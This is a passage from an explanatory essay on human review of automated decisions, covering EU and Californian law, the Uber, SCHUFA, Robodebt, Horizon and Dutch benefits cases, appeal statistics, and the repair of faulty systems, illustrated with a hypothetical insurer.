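- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure

Remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, generally needs two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for policing and border control.

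Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The organisation must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design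 changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The exemption covers a type of system as well as the individual copies already sold. If a supplier lawfully sells one copy of a recruitment system before December 2027, an employer could buy an identical copy in 2029 and neither company would have to meet these oversight requirements. The July regulation also relaxed a more general training rule, so organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. The regulation left the oversight duties themselves in place.

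These duties may not apply to the insurer at all. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but probably not a system that decides claims for water damage.

#### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* explains that the prohibition does not apply if the person has given explicit consent, the decision is necessary for a contract, or the law authorises it. Organisations relying on consent or a contract must still let people obtain human intervention, give their views and contest the result.

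A decision falls outside Article 22 if a person was genuinely involved in making it. Drivers tested this rule in court after Uber closed their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber told the Amsterdam District Court that its software only flagged suspicious activity, that a specialised team then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before an account was closed. The court accepted this as meaningful human intervention, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. The Court of Appeal reversed that finding in 2023. It found on the facts that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as the barristers' chambers Fountain Court reported. A rule that two people must agree is therefore weak evidence of human involvement if the company cannot show what those people actually do.

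In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million over other account closures and suspensions, which dated from 2018 to 2022. *Automated decisions*, from the French regulator CNIL, reports that the authority found no person had intervened when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, or permanently removed some for low ratings. Uber disputes part of the finding and says it never automated permanent removals, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*.

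Human review at the end of a process may also come too late to prevent an earlier step from counting as an automated decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for lenders. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if lenders "drew strongly" on it, as the Law Society of Ireland's *Ruling to concern service-providers using AI* (2024) reports. The law firm Matheson would confine the ruling to its particular circumstances, but *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (2026) concludes from it and several national decisions that other intermediate outputs can also be automated decisions. On the broader view, if an insurer buys fraud scores and refuses nearly every claim above a certain score, the scoring could count as an automated decision even though a clerk signs the letters.

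#### California

California's privacy regulations define human involvement more precisely. The reviewer must know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision, analyse that output and any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Otherwise the regulations treat the technology as replacing human decision-making, and businesses must meet additional duties, such as giving people notice. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but not insurance claims.

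### A test for a token signature

These laws have different scopes, but they ask similar questions about the reviewer. An organisation could combine them into one test.

| Question | Basis | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| **Authority:** can the reviewer change the decision? | AI Act, California | Her permissions in the software, and what happened to colleagues who used theirs |
| **Evidence:** does she consider more than the system's output? | California | Which documents she opened before signing |
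| **Knowledge:** does she understand the subject and the system's usual faults? | AI Act, California | Whether she can explain a decision without repeating the system's wording |
| **Time:** can she finish a proper check? | Implied by all of them | Minutes per case, compared with a careful check |
| **Effect:** does her view influence the result? | Uber and SCHUFA rulings | Decisions she changed, and whether an earlier score had already settled the matter |

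A signature is only a token if the reviewer lacks authority, evidence, knowledge or time. For example, a reviewer who may change any decision but has ten seconds for each cannot use that power. None of these laws sets a minimum time. In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Eva Buddeberg (2026) explicitly states that oversight is effective only if the reviewer is free enough from time pressure to examine the decision critically.

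IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies often point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight. A reviewer's job title on a chart is weak evidence, because it doesn't show whether she opened the file.

The question about effect is harder to settle with a number. In his commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, the lawyer Thomas Helbing treats human involvement as real if the person has the power to review the result on its merits and change it, and uses that power. But a conscientious reviewer of an accurate system will rarely change anything. At the insurer's usual catch and false correction rates, reviewers approve about 97% of decisions when 4% are wrong, and about 99% when 0.5% are wrong. Near-total approval is suspicious only if it is higher than expected given the system's error rate.

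The result of the test matters to customers as well as to regulators. Helbing points out that the right to obtain human intervention no longer has a purpose once a person has reviewed a decision on its merits. An insurer that wrongly presents a token signature as a real review may therefore deprive customers of a right they would have had if it had called the decision automatic.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

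In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies on the use of algorithms by public bodies and argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse.

1. Governments want to use algorithms for serious decisions, such as who receives benefits, despite worries about errors and bias.
2. Policies answer these worries by requiring a person to oversee the algorithm or make the final decision.
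3. Research shows that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect. They follow bad advice, and often override good advice.
4. Human oversight therefore leaves the original problems in place, but makes the algorithm seem safe enough to use.
5. When something goes wrong, agencies and suppliers can shift the blame to front-line staff.

The 2016 US case *State v. Loomis* illustrates the fourth step. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, although the company kept its method secret. The score could not determine the sentence, and judges had to receive written warnings about its limits. The ruling did not require evidence that the warnings would change how judges used the scores.

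Article 14 of the EU AI Act now names automation bias. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the article for not acknowledging that trust in an accurate system makes people miss its failures, which is no longer a fair criticism. But the article only requires that overseers can "remain aware" of the bias, and awareness doesn't help a reviewer who hasn't been shown the second page of a plumber's report.

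The third step is the weakest. Combined teams often do worse than the stronger partner alone, as Margondai and colleagues note, but a person with independent evidence and enough time may still catch many errors. Green's case is strongest against rules that require a person to be present but don't require that person to be able to do the job. The fourth step also depends on what agencies would do without the rules. Some might abandon a flawed system, while others might run it with nobody watching.

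#### Institutional design

Green proposes overseeing the institution instead of relying on the individual reviewer. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. The agency would bear the burden of proof before anyone is harmed, and front-line clerks would no longer have to make up for its purchase of a bad algorithm.

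Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), starts from the possibility that overseers are incompetent or have bad incentives. He borrows safeguards from democratic government, including limited terms and collective decisions. An insurer could apply these by rotating reviewers and having a panel decide difficult refusals.

Both proposals take time, and evidence about one version of a system may not hold for the next. They also fit public bodies better than private companies. The insurer's customers do not vote on its software, so a regulator or outside auditor would have to fill that role.

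#### Performance standards

Lawmakers could instead require a result and leave the method to each organisation. An insurer, for example, might have to show that its reviewers catch at least half of wrong refusals under their normal workload. Each organisation would then have to test Green's general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms against data on its own reviewers. If they failed the test, the organisation could not cite their presence as a safeguard.

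Article 14 requires "effective" oversight but sets no figure for how well reviewers must perform. A single figure for every system would be a mistake, since even good reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Performance standards also depend on agreement about the right answer, which may not exist in disputes over "reasonable care". Measuring reviewers' performance is a separate problem, and managers could meet a badly chosen target without protecting anyone.

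#### Shared responsibility

The remaining reply concerns blame. Buddeberg does not address Green, but she argues that responsibility includes having duties in advance and being able to justify one's actions to the people they affect, as well as being found liable after the event. If nobody understands why a system reached its conclusion, she points out, the human intermediary cannot justify it and can at best explain why the organisation uses the system.

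She draws on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who wanted to supplement individual liability with responsibility shared by everyone whose actions contribute to an injustice. Liability alone lets people excuse themselves by saying they did not know, were following their employer's instructions or had no power to change anything. A claims reviewer, a software supplier and a manager could each offer one of these excuses for the same wrongly refused claim.

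Sharing responsibility could make the problem worse if each party waits for the others to act. Buddeberg, following Karl-Otto Apel, holds that shared responsibility does not replace individual responsibility and includes making sure that someone is assigned each task. In the insurer's case, the supplier would answer for known faults it failed to disclose, the manager for the workload and the decision to use the system, and the reviewer for what she could reasonably have found in the time she had. If prosecutors and courts had divided responsibility this way in Tempe, Vasquez would still have had to answer for looking at her phone, and Uber for relying only on her attention.

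### Two hundred refusals a day

Suppose one of the insurer's reviewers signs 200 refusals in an eight-hour day, and the letters tell customers that a person has reviewed their claim. She has handled claims for ten years and knows the policies well. The software lets her overturn a refusal only with her manager's consent. Her screen shows the system's summary of each claim, and the logs show that she opened the full file for nine of yesterday's 200 claims. Last week she signed 1,000 refusals and changed none.

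Her signatures are token despite her experience, because she passes the test on knowledge but fails almost every other part. She has 2.4 minutes for each claim, when a careful check takes 12. Her authority depends on somebody else's consent, and she rarely looks at the evidence. An accurate system wouldn't explain her record either. If 4% of those refusals were wrong, a reviewer working at the insurer's usual rates would have changed about 34 of the 1,000, including some by mistake. Even if only 0.5% were wrong, that reviewer would have changed about 13.

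Even with 200 refusals to sign, she might really review some of them. Suppose 180 were for policies that had expired, which she could confirm in a minute each. That would leave her 15 minutes for each of the other 20. If the logs showed that she checked those 20 at length and occasionally changed a decision, and she could make the changes herself, her review of them would be real. The insurer could let a program confirm the expiry dates and stop asking her to sign the refusals for expired policies.

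If all 200 need judgement, proper checks would take 40 hours a day, so the insurer would need five reviewers, who would cost $3,000 in total, compared with $600 for one. At a 4% error rate and its usual figures, the insurer would still gain $2,760 a day after paying the reviewers, so it should hire them and let them change decisions.

At a 0.5% error rate, where routine checks cost more than they save, the insurer would do better to stop collecting signatures and tell customers that the decisions are automatic. Under the GDPR, it would then have to qualify for one of the exceptions in Article 22, and might have to argue that automatic refusals are necessary for the insurance contract. It would also need someone with the time and authority to reconsider a refusal when a customer asked.

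## Contesting a decision from outside

Someone at the insurer with the time and authority to reconsider a refusal can help only the customers who ask. Asking is also work, and people outside the insurer do most of it: the customer, her plumber, and perhaps a relative who is good with forms, a lawyer or an advice charity. The customer has an advantage over a reviewer because she was at home when the pipe burst and has $6,000 at stake. But she can't open the insurer's records or change its decision, and nobody pays her for the hours she spends contesting it.

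### Five steps from refusal to correction

People can get stuck at any of these steps.

1. The customer learns that a system made the decision. If she thinks a claims handler read the plumber's whole report, she will argue about corrosion. If she knows that software read it, she may ask which pages it received. A letter with a reviewer's token signature hides this from her.
2. She obtains the reasons. "Your policy excludes gradual leaks" gives her the rule, but not the evidence that the leak was gradual. Organisations may also withhold reasons to protect trade secrets or to avoid helping fraudsters.
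3. She gathers evidence, such as the report's second page and dated photographs. This is harder when the dispute concerns something that happened years ago, or when the organisation holds the records.
4. She reaches someone with the power to change the decision. The staff who answer the telephone may have no such power, and an independent appeal can be slow. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) gives figures for Australia's general appeals tribunal in the 11 months to May 2024. The median case took 16 weeks for welfare and child support, but 127 weeks for immigration and citizenship. Welfare appeals were free, while some others cost between A$1,121 and A$3,496.
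5. She gets the correction to stick. The money has to arrive, and the system must not refuse the same claim again next month. The correction may also fail to reach other customers with the same problem.

Few people might finish a five-step process even if no step is very hard. If 55% of those who reached each step completed it, only 5% would complete all five.

### Three disputes that took years

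In three public scandals, people spent years disputing what a computer system had indicated about them. None of the systems needed advanced AI.

| | Robodebt (Australia) | Childcare benefits (Netherlands) | Horizon (United Kingdom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system asserted | A welfare recipient had under-reported earnings and owed money | A parent's benefit claim carried a high risk of error or fraud | A post office branch had less money than its accounts required |
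| Who disputed the result | Recipients, tribunal members and lawyers | Parents, their lawyers and the national ombudsman | Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran branches |
| Main obstacle | The government kept using a method that a tribunal had repeatedly rejected | Courts upheld a rule that a small fault could cost a parent the whole benefit | The Post Office and its supplier controlled the evidence |
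| What ended it | Legal advice and court cases in 2019 | Press and parliamentary pressure, and a change in case law in 2019 | A group action by 555 claimants, which they won in 2019 |

#### Robodebt and the rulings nobody applied

Robodebt took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and claimed benefits while out of work in the second. The system would calculate her income as A$1,000 every fortnight, including those for which she had truthfully reported nothing. She would have to disprove this, possibly with payslips from as long ago as 2010, or the government would demand money back.

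Between July 2015 and November 2019 the government unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion of debts against about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Beach's (2026) judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

Some recipients took their cases as far as the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace a department's decision with its own. In 424 cases, about one for every thousand people affected, it found that averaging was the wrong way to assess all or part of a debt. The government appealed none of these rulings. The count comes from the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, and the minister Bill Shorten, a political opponent of the governments that ran it, cited it in parliament (*Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*).

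An appeal would have made the rulings public. The tribunal's first tier held its hearings in private and did not publish its decisions, so recipients could not easily discover that others had won with the same argument. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the Royal Commission's finding that the responsible department avoided bad publicity by not appealing. Even inside government, the rulings did not always reach the people who needed them. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran internal reviews of welfare decisions admitted she had never read a 2017 tribunal finding that such debts were not legally enforceable.

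The Ombudsman, who investigates government departments, did not stop the scheme either. His office concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation.

In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. The Federal Court found against the scheme late that year. A law firm began a class action in November on a no-win, no-fee basis, and the Federal Court considered it unlikely that anyone could have brought the case otherwise (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, 2021).

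Even these lawyers lacked important evidence. When the court approved a A$112 million settlement in 2021, the judge saw little to show that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In June 2026 Beach approved a new settlement worth up to A$548.5 million in addition to the first.

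Departments can still resist a tribunal's reasoning. In August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on another method that the Department of Social Services used to recalculate debts. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the department announced two months later that it would review the affected debts using its own interpretation of the law. If a department believes a tribunal is wrong, an appeal to a court would settle the question for everybody.

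#### Horizon and the missing evidence

In 1999 the Post Office began installing accounting software called Horizon in its branches. If Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office usually demanded the money from the sub-postmaster. To prove that a software fault was responsible, sub-postmasters needed technical records that the Post Office and the supplier, Fujitsu, controlled. Many also said that the helpline had told them nobody else was having the same trouble.

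The law made this worse because English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. The sub-postmasters could not get that evidence. Lee Castleton, who had no lawyer, disputed a shortfall of about £25,000 in the High Court. He lost in 2007 and had to pay about £321,000 in costs. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, most of which the Post Office had prosecuted itself.

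The sub-postmasters succeeded after 555 of them pooled their claims. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Legal and funding costs took most of their £57.75 million settlement, and hundreds of convictions stood until Parliament overturned them in 2024.

#### The Dutch benefits case and the rule behind the decision

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which benefit claims its staff should examine. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials could then demand back a whole year's childcare benefit, often many thousands of euros, because a parent had failed to document a small part of the costs. Many parents could not find out what they had done wrong. Some who obtained their files found that officials had blacked out much of the text.

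Parents who reached a judge usually lost. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, criticised the courts as well as ministers and officials, and the government resigned in January 2021. A perfect explanation of the risk score might have helped parents to show discrimination, but they would still have lost under the all-or-nothing rule.

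### Why appeal figures mislead

US health insurance has some of the best current figures on appeals. They cover all refusals because insurers do not report those involving AI separately. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled people. HealthCare.gov is the federal marketplace for people who buy their own insurance. The figures in the table come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) and *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026).

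| Type of refusal | Refusals | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, requests to approve care in advance (2024) | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Traditional Medicare, requests to approve care in advance (2022) | 72,029 | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, claims within the insurer's network (2024) | about 85 million | 0.3% | about 34% |

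The 80.7% success rate for Medicare Advantage appeals may overstate how often the original refusals were wrong because, as KFF points out, some requests may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied on appeal. Success rates also varied by company, from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. Some HealthCare.gov refusals went unappealed because patients had no reason to contest them, not because they gave up. About a quarter of the reasons that insurers gave for refusing claims were administrative, such as a duplicate claim.

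Many patients also don't know that they can take a dispute outside their insurer. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. Marketplace customers took at least 5,881 cases to an outside reviewer in 2024, about 4% of the refusals that insurers had upheld on a first appeal.

#### The insurer's 32 appeals

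Suppose 2,000 of the invented insurer's 10,000 weekly decisions are refusals, and 300 of those refusals are wrong. If 5% of the wrongly refused people appeal, they file 15 appeals. If 1% of the 1,700 rightly refused people also appeal, they file another 17. If the insurer decides every appeal correctly, it reverses 15 of the 32.

The reversal rate is therefore 47%, but the error rate among refusals is 15%. Nobody appeals the other 285 wrong refusals. The week's remaining 100 errors are payments the insurer did not owe, which customers have little reason to contest.

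The next table keeps the 300 wrong refusals and changes only who appeals.

| Wrongly refused people who appeal | Rightly refused people who appeal | Appeals | Reversals | Reversal rate | Wrong refusals left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 32 | 15 | 47% | 285 |
| 5% | 5% | 100 | 15 | 15% | 285 |
| 5% | 0.1% | about 17 | 15 | about 90% | 285 |
| 50% | 10% | 320 | 150 | 47% | 150 |

The reversal rate equals the error rate only when both groups are equally likely to appeal. It also does not measure how many wrong refusals the appeals have corrected, since the first and last rows have the same rate.

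The same confusion appears in a 2023 lawsuit, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, in which patients' families alleged that a tool for predicting how much nursing care people need had an error rate of 90%. They based this figure on the share of appeals that patients won, but they also stated in their complaint that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides who gets coverage. A 90% reversal rate could come from a system that is wrong in 90% of refusals, or in 15% of them, as in the table's third row. To find out which, somebody has to examine a random sample of all refusals, including those that nobody disputed.

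The insurer can also save money when few people appeal. If each wrong refusal withholds $2,000, the 285 that nobody appeals each week save it $570,000.

### Unpaid work for customers

In *AI and the reshuffling of labor*, the philosopher Lisa Herzog (2026) argues that automation moves work to customers as well as between employees. She describes visiting a castle garden in Normandy, where the ticket seller asked her and her husband to check a German leaflet that AI had translated. It had turned a lookout point on the map into a "point of view". The couple spent much of their visit correcting the text. They enjoyed it, but realised that they were probably taking a job from a local translator. Herzog writes that in such cases the translation becomes cheaper, but "not because less work has been done".

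In her other, less pleasant example, she heard an elderly man in a post office queue describe his failed attempts to have a mistake corrected by telephone, many of them through automated systems. New spelling mistakes had appeared, and his phone battery had run out while he waited. The employee at the counter then had to deal with his frustration.

These anecdotes do not show how much work AI has moved. A reader replied to Herzog that without machine translation the garden might have had no German leaflet at all. Another noted that cash machines and self-service checkouts moved work to customers long before language models. A third found an automated assistant helpful because it recognised that his vehicle registration was an unusual case and got an employee to call him within twenty minutes. Automation can evidently also help people reach an employee faster, if the organisation designs it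 to.

Herzog's point about cost does apply to the insurer. If an appeal takes a customer five hours, the 32 customers do 160 hours of unpaid work a week to get 15 decisions corrected, or almost 11 hours per correction. Reviewers who spent 12 minutes on each of the 2,000 refusals would need 400 hours. At their usual 60% catch rate, they would correct 180, or one every 2.2 hours, but would also wrongly pay 17 claims. Appeals take far more labour per correction, but look cheaper in the insurer's accounts because those accounts leave out the customers' time.

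Many customers would reasonably decide not to appeal. If the customer values her time at $25 an hour, five hours cost her $125. Even with a 47% chance of success, she would lose money on average by appealing against a refusal of less than about $266. A system could make small mistakes like this for years, and few people would find it worthwhile to object.

### Contestability by design

An organisation can plan for disputes when it builds a system. Kars Alfrink and colleagues, in *Contestable AI by Design* (2023), reviewed earlier research and drew from it five features that make an AI system easier to contest. For the insurer, these might mean:

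- a safeguard, such as a second system that looks for reasons to pay before a refusal goes out
- a chance for the customer to correct the facts before the decision becomes final
- an explanation of the decision
- a way to request review by a person who can change it
- tools that let customers or outside groups examine how the system treats many claims

They also recommend six practices for developers and operators, including continued quality checks after launch and third-party oversight. A customer who sees the facts in advance could point out the missing page before the insurer refuses her claim, whereas a complaints form added to a finished system would help her only after the refusal.

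The framework organises existing proposals, and Alfrink and colleagues did not test whether systems with these features correct more wrong decisions. The features also would not help much if the organisation ignored the disputes it lost. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a tribunal often ruled for the victims, but the government continued the scheme despite those rulings.

The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address that problem more directly. The Commission proposed that departments tell people when they use automated decisions, explain the process in plain language, publish the rules and algorithms, and provide a clear path to review. It also recommended that significant tribunal rulings reach senior officials and the public, and that debt collection generally stop while a person disputes the debt. The insurer could publish anonymous summaries of successful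 appeals, so that the next customer with a burst pipe would know which argument had worked. Repairing the system includes deciding what else the insurer must change after losing an appeal.

#### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act helps with the second of the five steps. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

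Unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, the right also covers decisions in which a person took part, so a company can't avoid it by having a clerk sign the letter. But it covers only the uses in Annex III, excluding critical infrastructure, so it probably does not help the owner of the kitchen. Few people are likely to be able to rely on it before the postponed high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

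The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved in solely automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a woman who could not get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that the company had to explain, in a form she could understand, how it had used her data to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

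Article 86 does not itself entitle anyone to a new decision, but an explanation is still useful if it tells the customer what to dispute. "The system treated the leak as gradual because the plumber's first page mentions corrosion" would lead her to check the second page. "The system considered your policy and supporting documents" also describes the AI system's role, but it would not tell her what to dispute.

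### When machines write the appeals

KFF notes that AI tools may help patients and providers to appeal. If appeals become easy, people may use AI to send them in enormous numbers, as may already be happening with papers submitted to the STOC conference. An insurer might then receive thousands of long, confidently worded letters, some with invented facts, while people with good cases waited behind them.

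The cost need not rule out easy appeals. Suppose all 2,000 people the insurer refuses in a week appeal, and each appeal takes a reviewer half an hour. At the insurer's usual rate of $75 an hour, the work costs $75,000. If the reviewers decide correctly, they return $600,000 to the 300 people it wrongly refused. Reading every appeal would be worthwhile if more than about 1.9% of refusals were wrong. The insurer would not choose to do this on financial grounds, because it would bear the cost while the customers received the money, so a regulator might have to require it.

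The delay is a more serious problem. Those appeals would take 1,000 hours a week to review, compared with 16 for the original 32, and a reviewer in a hurry may just confirm the system's decision. Appeal fees would reduce the number but also deter people with small claims or little money. The insurer could instead ask each customer to name the fact or policy clause she thinks it got wrong, and have a person read the appeals with new evidence first.

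It could also group appeals that raise the same question. If 500 customers object to the same reading of "gradual leak", a senior reviewer can settle the meaning once, and staff can then check which claims it affects. A large number of letters would not prove the customers right, since thousands of people could copy one published template. But hundreds of thousands of Robodebt recipients shared the same valid objection, and the government mostly heard it one case at a time.

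## Repairing the output, its effects and the system

Suppose the owner of the kitchen wins her appeal ten weeks after the refusal, and the insurer pays her $6,000. The insurer could easily close the file there, even though the refusal has by then had other consequences and the system is still deciding claims the same way.

### One refusal, three repairs

| Repair | What it involves for the kitchen claim | Who can do it |
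|---|---|---|
| Correct the output | Change "refused" to "paid" and send the money | A reviewer with authority over the claim |
| Undo its effects | Refund what the refusal cost her and correct the records it altered | Several departments, and companies that received those records |
| Change the system | Supply every page of the plumber's report, and have the system look for clauses that grant cover as well as exclusions | Whoever controls the system's inputs and instructions |

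The customer had paid for the repairs with a credit card that charges 24% a year, so ten weeks cost her about $277 in interest. The insurer had recorded a maintenance problem at her address, added $180 to her next premium, and sent the record to a database that other insurers consult. Changing the decision in the claims software corrects none of this. Staff can trace the record only if somebody noted where it went. The insurer can't undo the ten weeks she spent without a usable kitchen; it can only apologise or compensate her for them.

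The third repair matters most to other customers. Suppose the missing pages and one-sided instructions cause 12 of the insurer's 300 wrong refusals each week. If the insurer corrects only the outputs, it will wrongly refuse 624 such claims in a year. If 5% of those customers appeal, reviewers will find the same missing page about 31 times, and about 31 customers will get their money. The other 593 will lose nearly $1.2 million in total, at the usual $2,000 each.

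Changing the system when the kitchen appeal succeeds prevents another 12 wrongful refusals a week, but it doesn't repay the roughly 120 people wrongly refused during the previous ten weeks. The insurer has to go back and find them. If it can narrow the search to 400 refusals, checking them costs $6,000. Reviewers with the usual 60% catch rate would find 72 of the 120 and return $144,000, while wrongly paying about three of the other 280 claims.

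A change to the system can also cause new errors. If the new instructions fixed all 12 wrong refusals but made the system wrong in 0.2% of its other decisions, they would add about 20 errors a week. The insurer should run the changed system on old claims with known answers before using it to decide new ones.

### Articulation work and the study of repair

Undoing the effects of a refusal takes many phone calls. Somebody has to reopen a closed claim, persuade the accounts department to refund a premium that its own software shows as correct, and make sure the database entry is right before the policy comes up for renewal. Sociologists call this articulation work, which means fitting tasks together so that a process runs. The term comes from Anselm Strauss, who studied hospitals, where somebody has to make sure a scan is ready before the surgeon needs it. People do articulation work even when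 nothing has broken, but a breakdown creates more of it because the usual order of tasks no longer applies. In *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999), Susan Leigh Star and Strauss discussed how organisations can notice such work and still overlook the people who do it.

*Talking about Machines* (1996), by the anthropologist Julian Orr, is an early close description of repair as skilled work. Orr accompanied technicians who serviced photocopiers for Xerox. Their manuals set out sequences of tests, but these did not cover every failure. Technicians worked out the remaining faults partly by telling each other stories about earlier ones and comparing the details. They also had to maintain the relationship with customers, who might have been misusing the machine or have lost patience with it. Similarly, a claims reviewer may recognise a missing page because a colleague complained about one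 last month. An insurer that gives every reviewer a separate queue and no time to talk will lose that kind of knowledge.

Accounts of technology usually begin with invention. Steven Jackson's essay *Rethinking Repair* (2014) proposed beginning with breakdown and decay instead, and treating the constant work of putting things back together as a source of new things. Christopher Henke and Benjamin Sims, in *Repairing Infrastructures* (2020), separated repair that restores an existing order from repair that changes it. Paying the kitchen claim is the first kind, and rewriting the system's instructions may be the second. Arendt's definition of work as the making of durable things leaves it unclear where mending belongs. Jackson's starting point helps people notice work that others ignore, but it is harder to use for prediction, because a determined reader could call almost any change to a system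 a repair.

### Machines that need attendants

Field researchers often find people helping automated systems work, even when there has been no dramatic failure. *Smoothing Out Smart Tech's Rough Edges* (Katzenbach, Pentzold and Viejo Otero, 2024) brings together two studies of this. In the first, researchers visited two German supermarkets in 2019 and early 2020, where they watched customers use self-service checkouts, tried the machines themselves and interviewed nine shoppers. The second, in 2021 and 2022, looked at moderators who review social media posts, through seven interviews, a focus group and a visit to one of the moderators' social events.

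Errors were routine at the checkouts. Customers who often used the machines learned to expect the alarm and call a clerk, more than to avoid setting it off. Other shoppers helped or stared. In the moderators' offices, software processed most disputed posts. People judged those that depended on context, often by asking a colleague across the room about Mexican slang or Iranian music. One moderator said "you need nothing" apart from the language to get the job. When companies sent moderators home during the pandemic, automated systems processed posts without human review. One moderator returned to an enormous number of reports from users who could not understand why their pictures or comments had been removed, and he thought the users were right.

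Katzenbach and colleagues call this human contribution the "human fix" and describe it as "a permanent and constitutive feature" of automated systems. Two small studies of particular machines can't establish permanence, and the researchers concede that they may have observed a passing phase of experimentation. On moderation, they argue that context and intention lie outside the post, where software cannot access them. This argument has weakened because current models can also read the surrounding conversation and know a good deal of slang.

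The term "human fix" also covers activities that further automation could affect differently. A shopper who scans her own tins is doing the cashier's former job, while a clerk who clears a false alarm is correcting a faulty output. A shop that charged customers automatically as they left would need no scanning, but somebody would still have to help a customer charged for another person's wine.

Ethnographers in Finland observed work closer to repair in a team responsible for primary healthcare data, where a software robot had taken over routine validation of records. (Such a robot is a program that carries out a fixed series of steps a clerk would otherwise do on screen.) The robot never fully broke down, but technical and organisational problems kept interrupting it and the team had to keep stepping in, so the researchers came to think of it as a human-assisted robot. They had not set out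 to study breakdowns, which makes it less likely that they found them only because they were looking. But they do not report an error rate or compare the team's hours before and after the robot arrived, so the robot may still have saved more work than it caused.

### Patches that leave the cause alone

RTBF, the public broadcaster for French-speaking Belgium, built a system to recommend news articles on its website. From May 2022 to June 2023 a researcher spent one or two days a week there as an assistant to the director of the department building the system. He attended meetings, collected about 900 pages of internal documents, recorded six hours of interviews, and matched each breakdown of the system with the repair that followed.

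Breakdowns exposed existing disagreements over what the system was for and which department should control it. Staff mostly avoided these disagreements when making repairs. Their quick fixes got the recommendations running again and protected the system's standing with sceptical colleagues. The researcher calls this patching and argues that it kept the system opaque, because each fix removed the reason the breakdown had given people to ask how the system worked.

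He saw the fixes himself, but mostly from inside one department, and he could not attend the executive committee or the director's private talks with the chief executive. His account of why people chose patches is therefore weaker than his account of what they did. A patch can also be the right first move. If a news site's front page breaks at noon, staff need to get it working within five minutes and can argue about editorial control that afternoon, but the patch leads to harm if they never return to that argument.

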